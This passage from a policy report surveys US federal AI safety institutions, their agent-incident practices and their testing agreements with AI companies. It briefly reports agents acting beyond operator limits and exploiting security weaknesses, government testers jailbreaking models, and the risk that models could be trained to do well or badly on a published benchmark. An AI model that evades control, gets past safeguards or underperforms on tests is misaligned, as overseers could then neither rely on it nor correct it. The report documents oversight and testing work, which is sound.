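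In October 2026 the unit, renamed CAISSI, and two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) groups them into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. To prepare, for instance, a developer gives an agent only the access it needs, restricts its network connections to an approved list, and builds a way to stop it quickly. The agencies told developers to expect agents to often find and exploit security weaknesses.

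The October practices deal with models evading human control, for which AI 800-1 has no practice of its own. The agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. If a criminal tells a model to break into a bank, or hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed. AI 800-1 covers only this kind of misuse.

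The newest document is a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), released on 24 November 2026. Uplift is how much better people do at a task when AI helps them, such as the rise from 10 successes in a hundred to 40 in the laboratory example. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

### Does SP 2400-801 replace AI 800-1?

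"SP" stands for Special Publication, a label NIST has long used for its guidelines, and the 2400 series is new. In August 2026 NIST still numbered a draft on designing evaluations in the old style, as AI 200-2, which it announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). By November its new drafts on the subject had SP 2400 numbers, probably because EO 14434 had told agencies to stop writing "AI".

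At least one of NIST's new document numbers continues an old one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) presents its revised taxonomy of attacks, numbered SP 2400-102, as building on the "historical" AI 100-2 series. If NIST converted AI 800-1 in the same way, it would become SP 2400-801, which is the number of the uplift draft.

The resemblance nevertheless seems to be only in the number. NIST has made no known statement that the uplift draft replaces AI 800-1, and the subjects are far apart in size. Measuring uplift is one method under one of AI 800-1's seven objectives. Even if NIST did mean to reuse the number, most of the older draft would have no replacement, as a comparison by objective shows:

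| Objective in AI 800-1 | Closest other NIST work | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify | None | Forecasts and threat profiles before training |
| 2. Plan | None | Matching expected abilities to safeguards |
| 3. Protect | SP 800-218A, on securing weights | Whether to build a model that is safe only if nobody steals it |
| 4. Measure | AI 800-2 and SP 2400-801 | Red-teaming of safeguards against misuse |
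| 5. Mitigate | None | Whether to limit or delay a release |
| 6. Monitor | October 2026 practices, for agents | Watching for misuse by users, legal protection for researchers, bounties |
| 7. Disclose | October 2026 practices, for control incidents | Regular transparency reports |

Some of the gaps are narrower than they appear in the table. The Generative AI Profile includes general actions against weapons information and abusive images. NIST may also return to misuse through its work on incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people. The report covers harms from misuse alongside malfunctions and attacks on AI systems. NIST plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and may produce new resources for model developers.

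The largest gap is under Objective 5. AI 800-2 and the uplift draft help a company measure more reliably what its model enables people to do. But NIST's most detailed advice on deciding whether the model is safe enough to release, and to whom, is still the January 2025 draft.

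## The consortium and the testing agreements with AI companies

On 29 August 2024, a month after releasing the first draft of AI 800-1, the AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which records how two parties intend to work together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with the companies on ways to measure abilities and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with the UK AI Safety Institute.

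*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could stop cooperating without breaking the law. FedScoop reported that the agreements still went further than the voluntary safety commitments 16 companies had made to the Biden administration, because they allowed the government to review the models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the testing in a statement quoted by SC Media and said he thought it was important "that this happens at the national level".

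The text of the memoranda is not public. NIST's announcement does not define a "major" model, set a minimum time for testing or specify who decides what to publish. It also does not mention any power to delay a release, even if the results are bad.

The agreements depended on the consent of the institute and the companies, so revoking EO 14110 did not end them. NIST updated its announcement on 4 February 2025, two weeks after the revocation, and the page still links the tests to Biden's order.

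### What the published tests found

In November 2024, the US and UK institutes published a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1. The testers had access to both models before release and compared each with existing models on biology, cyberattacks and software development.

For the cyber tests, the US institute used 40 public hacking exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text as proof. Claude solved 13, one fewer than the best comparison model. A month later, the best comparison model solved 14 and o1 solved 18, including three cryptography problems that none of the others had solved.

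A difference of one exercise in 40 is too small to rank two models. Claude solved 36% of the UK institute's own apprentice-level tasks, against 29% for the best comparison model. The US institute also tried to get past Claude's safeguards with publicly known techniques and succeeded in most cases.

Both reports came with a warning that the testers had limited time and resources. The Claude report came out about four weeks after the model, and the o1 report about two weeks after, so early customers could not consult them.

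After the change of administration, the unit (by then CAISI) focused more on security. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) described tests of both companies' systems, again conducted with the UK institute. OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, these could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported that government testers had found ways around its safeguards, and that one discovery led it to restructure them.

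These tests had a more direct effect than the 2024 reports, because each company changed its product as a result. But the public learned of the findings mainly from the companies, which could choose what to disclose.

CAISI didn't need an agreement to test models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because anyone can download their weights. Its evaluation, also published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

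The result on malicious requests is unlikely to be noise. The cost comparison is less robust, because prices change quickly and the result depends on which models the testers choose. The evaluation also served one of CAISI's new purposes, assessing AI from rival countries, which was not part of the 2024 agreements.

### The renegotiation and the agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda.

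NIST has given no date for the renegotiation. The Action Plan came out in July 2025, so the parties probably finished the revised terms between then and 5 May 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* mistakenly treated the deals with the three new companies as the renegotiated ones. MeriTalk and Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) said OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies that had renegotiated.

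All five companies now had an arrangement for testing before and after release. NIST's announcement gives more detail about the work than its 2024 predecessor did:

- Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to help with an attack tells testers little about what it could do for someone who had disabled the refusals.
- The agreements support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret information about weapons or foreign hackers.
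- Experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. The AI Safety Institute had set it up in November 2024, so it too outlasted EO 14110.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased. NIST's wording also covers post-release assessments and other research, so the figure is not a count of pre-release tests alone. There is no public breakdown by company, and only a handful of the evaluations have led to published reports.

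Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link first led to an error page and later redirected to CAISI's site. The removal does not seem to have cancelled the agreements, since Rozen, Acharya and Shakil still reported in June that the three companies had agreed to submit their models.

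In March 2026, CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI for a shared platform called USAi (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*).

### A second testing scheme under EO 14409

EO 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up another voluntary route for testing models before release. It concentrates on one danger, a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and gives the main decisions to security agencies. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

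1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark for advanced cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model reaches the classified threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks the developer, if it is taking part, for access to the model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
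4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can strengthen their defences before the wider release.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed the detailed framework by its August deadline. But officials told companies that they would not publish it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the document was expected to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk from insiders. It was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September, and there is no sign that the White House had released it by December.

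Secrecy is easier to justify for the benchmark than for the rules. A published cyber test could show attackers which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. Publishing a rule on how officials must protect a company's trade secrets would create neither problem. EO 14409 requires only the benchmarking to be classified, but it does not oblige the White House to publish the rest.

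Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concerns that secrecy might also deter firms that had not been briefed from taking part, because they knew too little about the terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The order requires no licence, but a company that depends on federal contracts or goodwill may not feel free to refuse.

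The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposed using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, with the government making the final decision. It also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Independent assessment would take extra time and money, though the centres the federation named already have secure facilities and government contracts.

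The effect on Britain is unclear. The 2024 agreements envisaged close work with the UK institute, but in August 2026 Axios reported that it was uncertain whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Companies have also reportedly been asked to show new models to US agencies before the UK institute. If they comply, the two countries could still share results, but it would be harder for them to test models at the same time, as they did with Claude and o1.

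Some officials thought the order gave a new group a job that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal also reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally.

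### Auditors hired by the companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The accord was described at the time as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

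The accord contained four commitments but no dates. In early December, the government's AI task force agreed on dates with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

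The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could meet the December date by signing a contract. An auditor may see more of a company's internal processes than a government team that tests a finished model. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, whereas CAISSI, as the unit is now called, has no financial stake in the result.

The accord and the testing agreements also cover different companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement but is not one of the accord's six companies. Meta and Nvidia are among those six but were not among the five companies with announced testing agreements in May.

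### A small unit close to the White House

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. The Associated Press reported the figure on 8 November 2026 in a story that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The story also described staff departures and repeated changes in leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April and lost the job within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

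The unit had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The halt seems to apply only to results about particular models, because CAISSI still issued guidance in October and November on handling incidents and running evaluations.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its own offices. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, so the details of the arrangement remain uncertain.

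Critics worry that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. If testers found that a popular model gave substantial help with biological weapons, for example, a White House that had promised the industry light regulation would have a motive to hide the result. With no published reports, outsiders would be unlikely to notice. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts.

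The counterargument is that a unit with $10 million and no permanent director needs powerful allies. Closeness to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps more money. It might also get test results to people who can act on them.

CAISI never had much formal independence to lose. It is part of a Commerce Department agency, the Commerce Secretary set its 2025 mission, and Congress had not written it into law by May 2026, although some members had introduced bills to do so. The pause in publication is therefore stronger evidence for the critics than the reported change in reporting lines. It came before that change and removed the main way for outsiders to judge the unit's work. The hoped-for benefits had not appeared by early November, but the arrangement was then too new for that to count heavily against it.

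### The consortium

Unlike the model-testing agreements, the consortium brings companies, universities and other organisations together to develop methods of measuring AI. NIST does not evaluate commercial products through it.

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in the Federal Register on 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed EO 14110. The consortium began work in January 2024 and grew from just over 200 members at its public launch that February to more than 280. Its original working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security.

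Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract that lets a federal laboratory and an outside organisation share staff, equipment and expertise. The laboratory may not pay its partner, so members cover their own costs. Unlike the memoranda with AI companies, a CRADA is binding, and NIST can change a member's terms only by amending it.

NIST used that route to change the consortium's priorities in 2025. Knight's Wired report, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models* (2025), describes a revised agreement sent to members that March. The revision dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members, added a request that they give priority to reducing "ideological bias", and removed tasks on tracking where content comes from and labelling synthetic material. These changes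 took away some of the consortium's original purpose more than a year before the word "Safety" was removed from its name.

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new members. NIST said that some earlier work would continue but that the focus would be on measurement, innovation and adoption, including wider use of American AI. It based the change on the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, EO 14179 and the AI Action Plan, so the consortium no longer relies on any instruction from Biden. Its work now falls to six task groups:

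- **Testing, evaluation, verification and validation:** writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that go on to private standards bodies.
- **Annotation for AI risks and validity:** develops tools for assessing risks and effects, for use in NIST's ARIA testing programme.
- **Evaluation and measurement methods:** identifies the most important gaps in evaluation science.
- **Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL):** works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.
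- **Documentation cards:** prepares standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- **Chemical and biological security:** restarts an earlier group that shares methods for measuring AI's relevance to those weapons.

BENGAL still addresses bias and misinformation, even though the Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF. But the setting is now intelligence analysis. BENGAL aims to make language models dependable enough for analysts, for whom a false or slanted summary is a practical problem.

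Existing members do not have to reapply but must sign another amendment to their CRADA. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, explain the terms. Organisations, including those abroad, can join at any time, but individuals cannot. Each organisation must name everyone who will contribute. Members may describe their role publicly only in a paragraph that NIST has written, though they may also share NIST's posts. They must send NIST drafts of any opinion pieces for clearance before publishing them.

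These limits stop companies from presenting membership as a government endorsement. They also make it harder for outsiders to learn what the consortium does and for members to criticise it publicly.

Outsiders can identify little finished work as the consortium's own. In the May announcement, NIST credited it with "laying a foundation for global AI metrology" (the science of measurement) but listed no completed guideline or standard. The Generative AI Profile drew on a separate public working group. NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests they had slowed or stopped. By December, none of the six groups was known to have published a result. The zero drafts will probably take longer than the documentation templates because they must pass through outside standards bodies.
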